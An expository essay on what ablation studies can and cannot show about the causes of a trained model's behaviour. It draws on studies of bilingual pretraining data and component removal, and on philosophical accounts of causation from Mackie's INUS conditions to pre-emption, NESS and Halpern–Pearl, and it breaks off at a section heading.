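# What Ablation Studies Show About the Causes of a Trained Model's Behaviour

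## What an ablation study compares

In an ablation study, researchers remove or disable one item in a system and compare the result with an otherwise matched case in which the item is present. With language models, the item may be a source of training data, a stage of training, or a part of the finished network, and researchers usually want to learn what some behaviour of the model depends on. People often conclude more than the comparison supports. They tend to call the item necessary for the behaviour if the behaviour goes away, and irrelevant if it stays.

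Language models trained on ordinary web pages pick up some ability to translate, although nobody sets out to teach it, and a small share of those pages contain two languages. In *The Role of Mixed-Language Documents for Multilingual Large Language Model Pretraining*, Shao, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested what those pages contribute. They paired English web text with French, German or Spanish, using about 60 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) per language, and trained models of 1.35 billion parameters from scratch, with and without the bilingual documents, which made up roughly 2% of the text. Removing these documents lowered the average score on BLEU, which measures how far a translation's wording overlaps with a human reference, from 22.3 to 9.8, but barely changed scores on understanding and reasoning tests. When the team put back only the parallel documents, which have the same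 content in both languages and made up about 14% of the bilingual set, the average BLEU score rose to 20.2. They concluded that explicit alignment between languages is "essential for translation".

### What "essential" could mean

The narrowest reading is that, with this corpus, this network and this much training, the documents were necessary for translation at the earlier standard. Some ability remained without them, since a score of 9.8 is some way above zero, and translation from French into English still scored 15.3 without any of the bilingual pages.

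A much stronger claim is that no model could learn to translate without such documents, whatever else it was trained on. Twelve models of one size, on three pairs of European languages, cannot establish that, and a result in *Just Go Parallel* (Qorib, Li and Ng, 2025) suggests otherwise. Qorib, Li and Ng trained 1.1-billion-parameter models on mostly English text with added Indonesian and Chinese. In one version they included both halves of every translated pair but shuffled the English, so that a sentence no longer stood next to its translation. That model scored 14.7 from Indonesian into English, against 1.5 for a model without the extra text and 27.5 for one with the pairs intact. The shuffled text gave no benefit from English into Indonesian. Keeping the pairs side by side helped a great deal, but from Indonesian into English the shuffled text alone gave about half of the improvement.

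Sufficiency is a separate matter, and the run with the parallel documents put back is the one that bears on it. Those documents were enough to restore most of the lost performance, given well over 100 billion tokens of single-language text from which the model had learned the two languages. Shao and colleagues trained no model on the parallel documents alone. (The philosopher J. L. Mackie's name for a factor in this position, a needed part of one sufficient recipe among several, is an INUS condition.)

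Calling an item a contributor means only that it raised or lowered the behaviour. The parallel documents clearly meet this definition. The evidence is weaker for code-switching documents, which mix languages without translating and made up 72% of the bilingual set. Putting them back raised the average by 2.6 points, and the entire gain came from the Spanish and French pairs.

People often most want to know a behaviour's main cause, which is what they can learn least about from a single removal. Identifying it would require comparing the removed item with everything else the behaviour depends on. Deleting all the French text would presumably have hurt French translation more than deleting the bilingual pages did, but few people would call French text in general the main cause of translation.

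### Stages of training and parts of a network

*Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) treats training as a sequence of phases, each starting from the parameters the previous phase produced. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across a very large and varied body of text. Midtraining continues this on a smaller, more specialised mixture, often heavy in code, mathematics and instructions, with some general text kept in. Fine-tuning uses a still smaller set, typically examples of the answers the developers want. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. Developers usually group fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as post-training.

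Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a 501-billion-parameter model trained on 23.8 trillion tokens in pretraining and 950 billion in midtraining, followed by fine-tuning and a reinforcement learning run with more than 100 million attempts. Because the stages build on one another, leaving out an early one also changes the starting point for every later one.

Most current language models are transformers, which pass a list of numbers for each token through a stack of layers. Training fixes the model's parameters, or weights, which are then the same for every input. Activations are the numbers the network computes from a particular input. Every layer contains attention heads, which bring information from other tokens to the current one, and neurons, single units that respond more or less strongly to some pattern in their input. Heads and neurons add their outputs to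 a running total that later layers use as input. The translation models above had 24 layers with 16 heads in each.

### Before training or after it

If researchers remove something before training, the network learns to reduce its errors in other ways, using whatever remains. If they remove a part after training, the network doesn't relearn anything, and the remaining parts still operate as they were trained to with that part present.

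Removing a component before training can have a very different effect from removing it afterwards. The detection transformer DETR locates and labels objects in photographs. Its encoder is a set of blocks that process the image before a decoder picks out the objects. DETR's developers trained a version without any encoder blocks, and it scored 3.9 points lower in average precision. In *Detection Transformers Under the Knife*, Hütten, Hölken and colleagues (2025) instead set a random half of the weights feeding the encoder's attention to zero in the finished network. This lowered a measure of how well the predicted boxes fit the objects by 39 points. The measures and the deletions both differ, so these figures don't show a tenfold difference in effect. The ranking of components is more informative. From the earlier results, the team had predicted that the encoder's attention would be the least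 sensitive of the main components, but it was the most sensitive.

Both results can be right, because training without an encoder can produce a fairly good detector, even though a detector trained with one depends heavily on it. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) describes an intermediate design, which damages trained networks and then trains them further to see how well they recover.

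### Specifying the two runs

Ideally, an ablation study compares two runs that differ in only one respect. In practice, something else takes the place of whatever was removed. A reader needs to know what the researchers removed, what replaced it, what they held fixed, how they measured the behaviour, and what result they would count as showing that the behaviour was absent.

Shao and colleagues made their "monolingual" corpus by removing the documents that their filter identified as bilingual. An automatic language detector flagged about 5% of documents as possibly mixed, and a larger language model then confirmed about 2% as bilingual. The corpus may still contain bilingual documents that this procedure missed.

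It is easy to overlook what replaces the removed material. The same team trained every model on 143 billion tokens from a corpus of about 120 billion, so each model saw some of its text twice, and the models trained without the bilingual pages repeated slightly more of the rest. This can hardly matter when the removed pages are 2% of the corpus, but it could if the removed source made up a third. Qorib and colleagues made the exchange explicit by dropping an equal amount of other text from the end of the corpus whenever they added parallel data. Researchers who ablate part of a network must also choose what replaces its activations. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) lists the common substitutes: zero, an average over many inputs, added noise, or the value from a different input. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) warns that zero, though it looks the most neutral, can cause disruptions that never arise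 in the network's normal operation.

It is often hard to choose what to hold fixed, because a removal tends to change several things at once. *ReuScope* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studied classifiers for images from swallowable cameras. Removing one source of training images took away nearly three quarters of the training set and cut balanced accuracy, the average success rate across ten types of finding, from 82.5% to 61.2%. It also reduced the number of batches in each pass through the data from 293 to 82, and the number of passes stayed the same, so the model received fewer updates. The team therefore trained a control on a random sample of almost the same reduced size, which scored 77.9%. Less data and fewer updates thus account for under 5 of the 21 points lost.

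They also repeated each condition with ten random seeds, which few people can afford to do when pretraining language models. Shao and colleagues trained one model per condition for each language pair, and Qorib and colleagues ran each experiment once. The drop in the opening case is large and appears in all six translation directions, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. A difference of a point or two from single runs would be much less reliable.

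Whether a source helped or hurt a classifier can depend on which images are used for testing and how accuracy is averaged. When Choi and colleagues scored the same classifiers only on images from the other sources, removing the big source raised balanced accuracy by 1.38 points but lowered plain accuracy, which gives common findings more weight, by 1.38 points.

### When a behaviour counts as absent

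A capability is something a model can do when suitably prompted or lightly trained, while a disposition is something it tends to do in given circumstances. One failed prompt is weak evidence that a capability is gone, so showing this requires trying hard to bring it out. One of Qorib and colleagues' models received all its parallel data at the start of training. It scored 7.4 when asked directly to translate from English into Indonesian, but 25.4 with five worked examples in the prompt. The first test alone would have suggested that the early data left little behind. Their model without parallel data stayed near 2.6 even with the five examples, which is much better evidence that it lacked the ability, though a short round of fine-tuning would have been a stronger test.

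To test for a disposition, researchers measure how often the behaviour occurs across a fair sample of the relevant circumstances, rather than looking for the best possible prompt. They also have to decide how low that rate must be before they call the behaviour absent. Zero occurrences in 1,000 independent trials is still compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a true rate of about 3 in 1,000, which may be too high for a rare but dangerous behaviour in a widely used model.

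A single score can mix changes in what a model tends to do with changes in its skill. Shao and colleagues looked at 1,000 attempts to translate from English into German. The model trained on the full corpus answered in German 86.6% of the time. The model trained without bilingual pages did so 43.6% of the time and otherwise mostly returned English, which is a change in tendency. Among the answers that were in German, BLEU was 17.4 for the full corpus and 7.7 without the bilingual pages, which comes closer to measuring skill. (A caption in the paper gives 25.1 and 18.5 for what seems to be the same comparison, which would make the loss of skill considerably smaller.) A little fine-tuning might well get the second model to answer in German every time without changing the quality of its German.

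### How laboratories use the word

The term "ablation" came into computing from brain research. The French physiologist Flourens damaged selected parts of animals' nervous systems to find which regions their behaviour required. *Neural Design Principles for Subjective Experience* credits him with pioneering this method, and *Franz Joseph Gall on the Cerebellum* reports that Georges Cuvier presented Flourens's findings in 1822. Hütten and colleagues trace the technical use of the term to Allen Newell, one of the founders of AI, who proposed in the 1970s to remove components from complex programs and see how performance changed.

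The term "ablation study" has since come to be used much more loosely. Hütten and colleagues note that it now covers tuning training settings, replacing components and changing the input, often to show that a new module is worth including.

The Beam report is a current example. Reflection AI requires that every proposed change to pretraining be "ablated" on what it calls a scaling ladder, a series of models from about 300 million to 6 billion active parameters (the ones in use for any given token). The team first fits a curve to the baseline models, L = aC^b + c, where L is the error on held-out text, C is the computation spent on training, and a, b and c are fitted constants. If a changed model reaches error L with computation C, its compute efficiency is the computation the baseline would have needed to reach L, divided by C:

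CE = (1/C) × ((L − c)/a)^(1/b)

A value above 1 favours the change, though the team treats shifts of less than 5% as noise from random seeds and sampling. In one such test, they compared their own tool for ranking English web pages by quality with an existing public one, and kept the corpus and the schedule for repeating good pages the same. Their tool scored 1.35, so the baseline would have needed 35% more computation to do as well. They also checked code and science text, where they expected little change because only the English web data differed. The comparison is carefully matched, but it replaces one tool with another rather than removing something, and it measures general prediction error, so it would not show which data a particular behaviour depended on.

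To test a new data source for midtraining, Reflection AI trains a small proxy model on a mixture that is half the previous large run's stable mixture and half the new source. The report calls this an ablation too, although it is closer to an addition test than a removal test. Compared with a run on the stable mixture alone, it also changes two things, by adding the new source and halving the share of everything else.

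A source's share of the training data also matters. The real midtraining mixture contains many small datasets, so a source that makes up half of the data in a proxy run will probably make up far less of it in the final run. Using a large share is sensible for screening because it makes corrupted text or an unwanted interaction easier to spot in a small run. But the proxy run can't show that the finished model needed the source. Testing that would require training on the full mixture with only that source left out, and even then the behaviour might remain because the model learned it from another dataset.

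## Mackie's analysis applied to removal tests

Mackie (1965), in *Causes and Conditions*, used a house fire to explain how something can cause an effect without being necessary or sufficient for it. Experts conclude that an electrical short circuit caused the fire. They know that it wasn't necessary, because an overturned oil stove could also have set the house alight, and that it wasn't sufficient, because the fire would not have started without flammable material nearby, or with a good sprinkler in the right spot. On Mackie's account, when they call the short circuit the cause, they mean that the short circuit, the flammable material and the lack of a sprinkler were together enough to start a fire, and that the other two conditions would not have been enough without the short circuit.

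A cluster like this is a minimal sufficient set: its members together guarantee the effect, and they would no longer do so if any one of them were missing. Members can be absences, like the missing sprinkler. Mackie assumed that an effect has some complete list of such clusters, and that it occurs exactly when at least one of them is complete. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Regularity and Inferential Theories of Causation* (2021) gives the general form, which in slightly simpler notation is

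E ↔ (F₁ ∧ F₂ ∧ …) ∨ (G₁ ∧ G₂ ∧ …) ∨ …

where ∧ means "and", ∨ means "or", and ↔ means "exactly when". Each bracket is one minimal sufficient set.

The short circuit is then an INUS condition of the fire, an insufficient but non-redundant part of an unnecessary but sufficient condition. Mackie first spelled out the N as "necessary", but he soon added that "nonredundant" was more accurate, because the part might have a substitute. For example, a dropped match could have started the fire in combination with the same flammable material and the same lack of a sprinkler. The short circuit is still non-redundant, because the flammable material and the lack of a sprinkler would not start a fire on their own.

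### A behaviour with two recipes

Take an invented example. A language model learns to tell legal chess moves from illegal ones if its training data include both a set of rulebooks (A) and a set of game records (B), or if they include a full chess course (C). Call the behaviour E. Then

E ↔ (A ∧ B) ∨ C

The minimal sufficient sets are {A, B} and {C}. There are eight possible training mixes:

| A | B | C | E | Complete minimal sufficient sets | Single removals that eliminate E |
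|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | yes | {A, B} and {C} | none |
| yes | yes | no | yes | {A, B} | A or B |
| yes | no | yes | yes | {C} | C |
| no | yes | yes | yes | {C} | C |
| no | no | yes | yes | {C} | C |
| yes | no | no | no | none | – |
| no | yes | no | no | none | – |
| no | no | no | no | none | – |

Removing only one source from the full mix never eliminates the behaviour. To eliminate it, a researcher would have to remove the course and either the rulebooks or the game records. In a mix without the course, removing the rulebooks is enough. A laboratory that used the full mix might therefore report that rulebooks are irrelevant, while one that used a mix without the course might report that they are essential. Both would have run their experiments correctly, and the same formula describes both cases.

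The results differ because "removing" something can mean striking it from a list of conditions or taking it out of an actual mix. Mackie's definition uses the first sense, which Strevens (2007) explains in *Mackie Remixed* with a story about a prince who breaks a jar by throwing a cannonball at it. If we strike gravity from the list of conditions that guaranteed the breakage, the remaining list leaves the strength of gravity open rather than describing a world without gravity, so it no longer guarantees that the ball hits the jar. Likewise, striking A from {A, B} leaves only B, which does not guarantee E, so A is non-redundant whether or not the course is in the mix. An ablation, by contrast, takes A out of an actual mix and leaves everything else in place, including any other complete recipe.

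### The causal field

Mackie thought that causal questions take some background for granted, which he called the causal field. Suppose a man who has been exposed to radiation develops skin cancer. If we ask why he has it now but didn't earlier, the field is his own life, and the radiation may be the cause. If we ask why he developed it when other men with the same exposure did not, the field is that group of men. The radiation can't be the answer then, because it doesn't distinguish him from the others.

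In an ablation study, the field is roughly what the compared runs share: the network, the training procedure, the rest of the data and the test. Single-language text was part of the field in Shao and colleagues' translation study, so their comparison couldn't identify it as a cause. Mackie thought the choice between counting a feature as part of the field and counting it as a possible cause was largely arbitrary, but a feature can't be both at once.

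The field also determines whether it is right to call A necessary or sufficient:

| What every run has in common | Formula for E | Status of A |
|---|---|---|
| None of the three sources is fixed | (A ∧ B) ∨ C | INUS condition |
| B is present | A ∨ C | Sufficient, not necessary |
| C is absent | A ∧ B | Necessary, not sufficient |
| B is present and C is absent | A | Necessary and sufficient |

In all four cases, Mackie calls A "at least" an INUS condition. The last three are limiting cases, in which A has no partners, no alternatives, or neither. If C is present in every run, E always occurs, and no experiment within that field can show what E depends on.

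### When removing an item eliminates the behaviour

The pattern in the first table holds in general, provided that adding an item to the mix never blocks the behaviour. In any run where E occurs, removing an item X eliminates E exactly when X belongs to every minimal sufficient set present in that run.

To prove this, suppose that some minimal sufficient set in the run does not contain X. Removing X leaves every member of that set in place. Those members are enough for E, and nothing else present can block it, so E still occurs. Therefore, if removing X eliminates E, X must belong to every minimal sufficient set present.

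Now suppose that X does belong to every minimal sufficient set present in the original run, but that E survives without X. The remaining items must then be sufficient for E. We can discard them one at a time, as long as those left are still sufficient, until no more can go. This leaves a minimal sufficient set that was present in the original run and does not contain X. That contradicts the assumption that X belongs to every such set, so E can't survive without X.

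Mackie called an item "necessary *post factum*", or necessary after the fact, if it belongs to every minimal sufficient set present on an occasion. In his cricket example, a team's wicket-keeper, the fielder who stands behind the batsman, is also a good batsman. He is injured, so he can't bat in the second innings, and his substitute drops a vital catch. Either misfortune alone would have lost the match, but without the injury the team would have won. Similarly, if the chess formula were (A ∧ B) ∨ (A ∧ C), removing the rulebooks from the full mix would eliminate the behaviour, but removing only one of the other two sources would not.

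### What a positive result establishes

Mackie's analysis of John Stuart Mill's Method of Difference shows why a single successful ablation supports the conclusion that the removed part, X, is at least an INUS condition of the effect, E, in this field. The method compares a case in which an effect occurs with a matched case in which it doesn't. If E is missing when X is absent, no sufficient set is complete in that case. Adding X brings E about, so X must belong to at least one sufficient set and complete it. The researcher can know this without knowing what else is in the set or what other sets exist, which Mackie compared to knowing that there is someone at the door without knowing who it is.

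The argument's premises are that some combination of the possibly relevant factors is both necessary and sufficient for E, and that the two cases match in every relevant respect except X. Experimenters usually have more trouble satisfying the second premise.

Baumgartner and Falk, in *Boolean difference-making*, call two such cases a difference-making pair: one factor changes, the effect changes with it, and the other factors in the formula stay the same. The rulebooks have one such pair in the chess example, namely the mix of A and B and the mix of B alone. One pair is enough to show that A matters somewhere. A failed removal does much less to show that A is irrelevant, because it only tests one background. There are four possible combinations of B and C, and removing A changes the outcome in only one of them. Removing C changes it in three of the four combinations of A and B. (Shapley values,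 a common measure in data attribution, take a weighted average over such backgrounds.)

As with the bilingual documents, a positive result does not show that the behaviour is impossible without X, or that X is enough to produce it. The course can replace the rulebooks, and the rulebooks have no effect without the game records.

A positive result also doesn't make X the main cause. In the mix of A and B, removing either source destroys the whole behaviour. If we treated each loss as that source's share of the credit, the shares would add up to 200%. Mackie thought it "quite arbitrary" to call one member of a minimal sufficient set the main cause and another secondary when both are equally non-redundant. There may be practical reasons to single one out, such as being easier to control, but the removal test doesn't provide them. The test also can't show that the items left untouched are irrelevant.

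The removed item may itself be a mixture. Mackie pointed out that a comparison can show that drinking wine causes intoxication before anyone knows that alcohol is the ingredient responsible. Later comparisons can divide the mixture into smaller parts, a process he called "progressive localization". Shao and colleagues did this in two steps. They first removed all the bilingual documents, which showed only that something in the bilingual set mattered. They then put back only the parallel documents.

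So far E has been either present or absent, but most measured behaviours come in degrees. Removing the bilingual documents eliminated E if E means "an average BLEU score of at least 15", but not if it means "at least 5". For quantities, Mackie made a separate but parallel argument that a factor is at least a partial cause if the amount of the effect changes when that factor changes and every other relevant factor stays constant. This avoids the arbitrary threshold, but it shows only that the documents contributed to the score.

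Training also involves chance, so a set of sources may produce a behaviour with most random seeds rather than all of them. Researchers who apply Mackie-style formulas to real data handle this roughly, using two measures that Baumgartner and Falk describe. Consistency measures how close a condition comes to being sufficient, and coverage measures how close it comes to being necessary. If nine out of ten runs with a given set of sources show the behaviour, that set's consistency is 0.9. Ten runs are a small sample, though, and anyone using such figures has to decide how much inconsistency to tolerate.

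### Data that suppress the behaviour

The proof assumed that adding data never blocks the behaviour. In practice, developers often add training examples precisely to make a behaviour less likely, and some data do so by accident. Suppose that a fourth source, D, contains games of a chess variant with different rules. These mislead a model that has learned from rulebooks and game records, but not one that has had the course:

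E ↔ (A ∧ B ∧ not-D) ∨ C

A mix of all four sources includes the rulebooks and game records, which on their own would be enough to produce the behaviour. If we overlooked the variant games (D), we would expect the behaviour to survive the removal of the course. It disappears instead, because the variant games stop the rulebooks and game records from producing it.

One remedy is to include the absence of D in the set, as Mackie did with the sprinkler. The set {A, B, not-D} is then incomplete in this mix, {C} is the only complete one, and removing the course eliminates the behaviour, as it should. Mackie later defined interference this way in *The Cement of the Universe* (1974), describing an interfering factor as one "whose negation is a conjunct in a minimal sufficient condition" (quoted in *Notes on Chapter 1 of Mackie's The Cement of the Universe*). Removing such a factor can also create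 a behaviour. If the mix is A, B and D, the model lacks E until someone removes the variant games.

A harder case arises when the same source supports one route and blocks another. Suppose the rulebooks use a notation that keeps the model from learning properly from the course:

E ↔ (A ∧ B) ∨ (C ∧ not-A)

When A, B and C are all present, the only complete set in this formula is {A, B}, which contains A. Yet removing A does not eliminate the behaviour, because the course then produces it instead. Philosophers call this pre-emption. The mismatch arises because the formula leaves out a minimal sufficient set, {B, C}, which guarantees E whether or not A is present.

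The result holds even for data that suppress a behaviour, as long as absences are counted and the list of minimal sufficient sets is complete. If E occurs both with X and without it, the rest of the run must be sufficient for E, so it contains a minimal sufficient set that includes neither X nor its absence. But researchers rarely have anything close to a complete list. If some of the data may be suppressing the behaviour, knowing which sources can produce it on their own isn't enough to predict the effect of a removal.

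How researchers define the behaviour can also make a suppressor look like a cause. The *Notes on Chapter 1 of Mackie's The Cement of the Universe* use an example from the philosopher Peter Geach. A heater alone would raise a room's temperature by 25 degrees in an hour, and a cooler alone would lower it by 10, so together they raise it by 15. If the effect is defined as a rise of exactly 15 degrees, the cooler is an INUS condition of it, and switching the cooler off eliminates the effect. But it would be absurd to conclude that coolers tend to warm rooms. Defining the effect as a rise of at least 15 degrees avoids the problem. For the same reason, an ablation study should report whether removing an item raised or lowered the behaviour, not only that the original result failed to recur.

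### The Manchester factory hooters

The best-known objection to Mackie's theory is that it counts some things as causes that merely accompany the effect. At five o'clock, hooters sound in Manchester's factories, and a moment later workers in London stop work. The hooters don't cause the Londoners to leave, but they turn out to be an INUS condition of it. Let T stand for its being five o'clock, M for the Manchester hooters sounding, and L for the Londoners leaving. In notation adapted from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy,

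M ↔ (T ∧ P) ∨ Q

L ↔ (T ∧ R) ∨ S

P is whatever makes the hooters sound at five, and Q is anything that would make them sound at another time. R is whatever makes the Londoners stop work at five, and S is any other reason they might leave.

Suppose the hooters sound and Q is absent. Then T and P must both hold, so it is five o'clock. If R also holds, the Londoners leave. M, not-Q and R are therefore jointly sufficient for L, and none of them can be dropped. By the definition, the hooters in Manchester are at least an INUS condition of the workers' leaving in London.

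Mackie accepted that his theory was at best incomplete and added a requirement of causal priority. Roughly, someone must in principle be able to prevent the effect by preventing the cause. By this requirement, the hooters in Manchester do not cause workers in London to leave work, because silencing the hooters would not keep those workers from leaving.

An ablation is this kind of test. Suppose someone surveys existing language models and finds that those trained on more computer code also reason better. The code might be responsible, or there might be a common cause, as with the hooters, if well-funded developers both collect more code and train for longer. A researcher who trains two matched models, one with the code and one without, removes the link between the developer's budget and the presence of code. Mackie made a similar point about randomisation in his 1965 paper. If an experimenter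 varies A by a means that affects the situation only through A, a common cause can't explain why the effect varies with A.

The same reasoning applies inside a trained network. A component that is active whenever a behaviour occurs may merely be responding to the same input as the components that produce the behaviour. Observing its activity can't rule this out. Disabling it is a better test, provided that doing so doesn't disrupt something else.

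Because of that condition, intervening answers most of the objection but not all of it. The removal may also change other things. Mackie considered a case in which a factor A was present when the effect occurred and absent when it didn't, but the same was true of an unnoticed factor K. In two further cases, the effect occurs with K but without A, and doesn't occur with A but without K. The original evidence then no longer supports A, since K explains all four cases. In Choi and colleagues' study of image classifiers, the drop in training updates could have been such a K, so they trained their control on a random sample to check.

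### How later philosophers repaired the theory

Some philosophers want to define causation purely through regularities, so they can't appeal to intervention, because to intervene is to cause something. In *Regularity Theories Reassessed*, Baumgartner defends a different repair, which Gerd Graßhoff and Michael May proposed in 2001. Mackie removed redundant members from each sufficient set but did not check whether whole sets were redundant.

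The hooters show what difference this makes. To keep the example short, suppose that five o'clock is sufficient by itself both for the hooters and for the Londoners' leaving. The following is then true:

L ↔ (M ∧ not-Q) ∨ T ∨ S

But the bracket with the hooters adds nothing. Whenever it holds, it is five o'clock, so T ∨ S already covers every case in which the Londoners leave. T can't be dropped, because if something else sets off the hooters at exactly five o'clock, Q is present and the bracket fails, but the Londoners still leave. Deleting the bracket removes the hooters from the formula and keeps the time of day. Baumgartner says in *A Regularity Theoretic Approach to Actual Causation* that the NESS test, a close relative of Mackie's analysis that lawyers use, has the same gap.

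Deleting redundant sets gives a better account of causes, but it can mislead someone who wants to predict the effect of a removal. In the example where rulebooks interfere with the course, this procedure would delete {B, C}, because the other two sets already cover every case in which the model learns the behaviour. But {B, C} explains why the behaviour survives after the rulebooks are removed. Predicting the effect of a removal therefore requires the full list of minimal sufficient sets, including those that the causal formula leaves out.

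The repair also depends on knowing about the relevant factors. An observer with no record of the time would have no reason to delete the hooters. Baumgartner therefore requires that a cause stay non-redundant no matter how many suitable factors are added to the analysis, which is hard to establish in practice.

Baumgartner and Falk found further redundancies that the earlier repair had missed. In one of their examples, three switches control two lights, which allows eight patterns. Four formulas for one of the lights fit all eight patterns, even after every redundant member and redundant set has been removed. Only one matches the wiring. It uses fewer switch positions than the others, and each of those positions has a difference-making pair.

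One objection to Baumgartner's theory is that it distinguishes causes from effects only where an effect has at least two alternative causes. Andreas and Günther (2024), in *A Regularity Theory of Causation*, accept that every effect in the actual world may have at least two, but they want a theory that could also handle an event with only one possible cause. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they have also shown that Baumgartner's theory can't both define causation in non-causal terms and apply to the widely discussed test cases, a problem their own theory inherits.

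Researchers who run ablations can mostly set this dispute aside, because they control what goes into each run. The number of training runs is a more practical problem. Working out a formula of this kind by testing every combination of sources would take eight runs for three sources and more than a million for twenty, and a single ablation provides only two of them.

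## When removal misses a cause: overdetermination and pre-emption

When removing a component makes no difference, the component may have been doing nothing, or something else may have produced the effect in its absence. Philosophers often illustrate the second possibility with two children, Suzy and Billy, who each throw a stone at a bottle. Either stone alone would break it. If both stones hit at the same moment, this is overdetermination, in which two or more sufficient causes are active at once. If Suzy's stone hits first, this is pre-emption, because her throw breaks the bottle and prevents the backup, Billy's throw, from breaking it.

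The but-for test counts C as a cause of E only if E would not have happened without C. Suppose Suzy and Billy each throw a stone hard enough to break a bottle, and the stones strike it together. Both throws fail the test, because the bottle would still have broken without either one, although nothing else broke it. Now suppose Suzy's stone arrives first and breaks the bottle. Her throw still fails, because Billy's stone would have broken the bottle a moment later. Billy's throw fails too, correctly this time, because Suzy's stone broke the bottle without any help from his. An ablation study that removes one item at a time would also get the same results in both cases.

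Mackie's kind of formula doesn't separate overdetermination from pre-emption either, because (A ∧ B) ∨ C fits both. In the invented chess example, if a training mix contains the rulebooks (A), the game records (B) and the full course (C), both recipes might shape the model throughout training. But if the course comes first, the model might make so few mistakes on the later rulebooks and game records that they hardly change it, which would make them a pre-empted backup.

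### Chains of dependence

The philosopher David Lewis said that an event E causally depends on an event C if E would occur with C and would not occur without it. He counted C as a cause of E if a chain of such dependences connects them, even when E does not depend on C directly.

This helps when the backup drops out early. Suppose Billy throws only if he sees that Suzy hasn't. By the time her stone is in the air, he has lowered his arm, so if the stone vanished then, nothing would hit the bottle. The breakage therefore depends on the stone being in flight, which depends on her throw. These two links correctly make her throw a cause.

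In the original story, Billy also throws a stone, and it is still in flight when Suzy's hits the bottle. Removing Suzy's stone from the air would not save the bottle, because Billy's would break it, so the chain of dependence from her throw to the breaking is missing its last link. Lewis called this late pre-emption. Chains of dependence also don't help when the two stones hit at the same time.

Lewis later allowed causes to influence how or when an effect happens, as well as whether it does. Fumerton and Kress (2001), in *Causation and the Law*, discuss a similar way to rescue the but-for test when a bullet and a poison kill a man at the same instant. The bullet counts as a cause because without it he would not have died in quite that way. But a pedestrian standing nearby also changed the exact manner of his death, because the pedestrian's gravity pulled slightly on the bullet. In a neural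 network, this standard would make nearly every active component a cause, because changing almost any of them alters the output in some decimal place.

A theory that defines causes by chains of dependence can also count too many events as causes. Suppose a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who sees it, ducks and survives. The ducking depends on the boulder rolling, and the survival depends on the ducking, but the hiker would also have survived if the boulder had never moved. Dependence is therefore not transitive, yet the theory still counts the boulder's rolling as a cause of the hiker's survival.

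### Three repairs

The legal scholar Richard Wright defends the NESS ("necessary element of a sufficient set") test in *Once More into the Bramble Bush* (2001). Under this test, a condition contributed to an effect if some set of actual conditions was sufficient for the effect and would not have been sufficient without it. When the stones strike together, one such set contains Suzy's throw, a clear path and a bottle in position, but not Billy's throw. Another contains Billy's throw but not Suzy's, so both throws are causes. When Suzy's stone arrives first, Billy's set would have to include a bottle still standing when his stone arrives. The bottle is already broken by then, so only Suzy's throw passes the test.

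The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl keep the but-for test but apply it while holding other things fixed. Lee and Bareinboim (2026), in *Productive Actual Causation*, write the case in which Suzy's stone arrives first as three equations:

Suzy hits = Suzy throws

Billy hits = Billy throws ∧ not-(Suzy hits)

Bottle breaks = Suzy hits ∨ Billy hits

In Halpern's 2015 version of the definition, something is a cause if changing it changes the outcome while some set of other variables is held at its actual values. A group of variables can also be a cause, provided that no smaller part of the group meets this condition. Billy's stone does not actually hit the bottle. If we hold that fixed and remove Suzy's throw, the bottle stays whole, so her throw is a cause. Billy's throw is not a cause, because whichever variables we hold fixed, Suzy's stone still hits the bottle when his throw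 is removed.

If the stones strike together, either throw is enough to break the bottle. With Billy's throw held at its actual value, the bottle breaks whatever Suzy does. Only changing both throws saves it, so the 2015 version counts the pair as the cause. The 2001 and 2005 versions also allow researchers to hold other variables at values they did not actually have. If they set Billy's throw to "no", the bottle breaks only if Suzy throws, so her throw counts as a cause by itself. The same reasoning makes Billy's throw a cause.

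These verdicts depend on which variables the equations include. Without the two lines about who hits, the pre-emption case also reduces to "Suzy throws ∨ Billy throws", and the definition no longer distinguishes it from overdetermination.

Holding other variables fixed can also create a dependence that doesn't exist in practice. Lee and Bareinboim describe a switch that sends current through one of two circuits, either of which lights the same lamp. If the unused circuit is held off, flipping the switch turns the lamp off. The Halpern–Pearl definition therefore counts the switch's position as a cause of the lamp being lit, although the lamp would be lit in either position. Lee and Bareinboim's definition avoids this by holding fixed only variables that flipping the switch would leave unchanged. Researchers who freeze the rest of a network while disabling one component risk creating the same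 kind of false dependence.

Strevens argues that Mackie's analysis already handles pre-emption. To be an INUS condition, Suzy's throw only has to be necessary to one set of true conditions that guarantees the breakage. It is necessary to a set that leaves out Billy's throw, even if it is redundant in a larger set that includes his. Billy's throw isn't necessary to any set that guarantees the breakage because, as Wright points out, the bottle was already gone.

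Mackie himself did not use his theory this way. In one of his examples, Smith and Jones commit a crime that other gang members would have committed if they had not. He concluded that their action did not cause the crime to be committed. He called it only a "producing cause", which by his definition covers almost anything that physically influences the details. Wright and Puppe (2016) attribute this to a double standard, in which Mackie required only non-redundancy when describing causal laws but something like the but-for test in particular cases.

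| Test | Stones strike together | Suzy's stone arrives first |
|---|---|---|
| But-for | Neither throw | Neither throw |
| Lewis's chains | Neither throw | Neither throw |
| NESS | Each throw | Suzy's throw |
| Halpern–Pearl, 2015 version | The pair | Suzy's throw |
| Mackie, as Strevens reads him | Each throw | Suzy's throw |

### An objection to sufficient sets

Fumerton and Kress doubt that the NESS test excludes pre-empted backups. In one of Wright's examples, a collapsed bridge blocks a river and keeps a ship from reaching port. Another bridge further along has also collapsed. Wright says that the further bridge is not a cause of the delay, because the ship never gets to it. But the further bridge has collapsed, and the ship is below it with no other route to port. Together with the laws of nature, these facts guarantee that the ship will not arrive, so the further bridge seems to pass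 the test.

Wright replies that he means causal sufficiency, in which every step from the condition to the effect must have taken place. Fumerton and Kress expected this answer and think it may be circular, since it uses causation to define causation. Strevens faces a similar case, in which someone resolves to smash a jar in ten minutes if it is still whole, but a prince breaks it first. The resolution guaranteed that the jar would break but did not cause the break. Like Wright, Strevens requires each step of the reasoning to match a real causal process, and he acknowledges that he takes those processes as given.

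The circularity is a serious problem for defining causation, but it matters less when studying a trained network, because researchers already know which components feed into which and can check whether a supposed process ran. However, they usually don't know which sets of components would have been sufficient to produce the behaviour.

### Each cause, or only the group?
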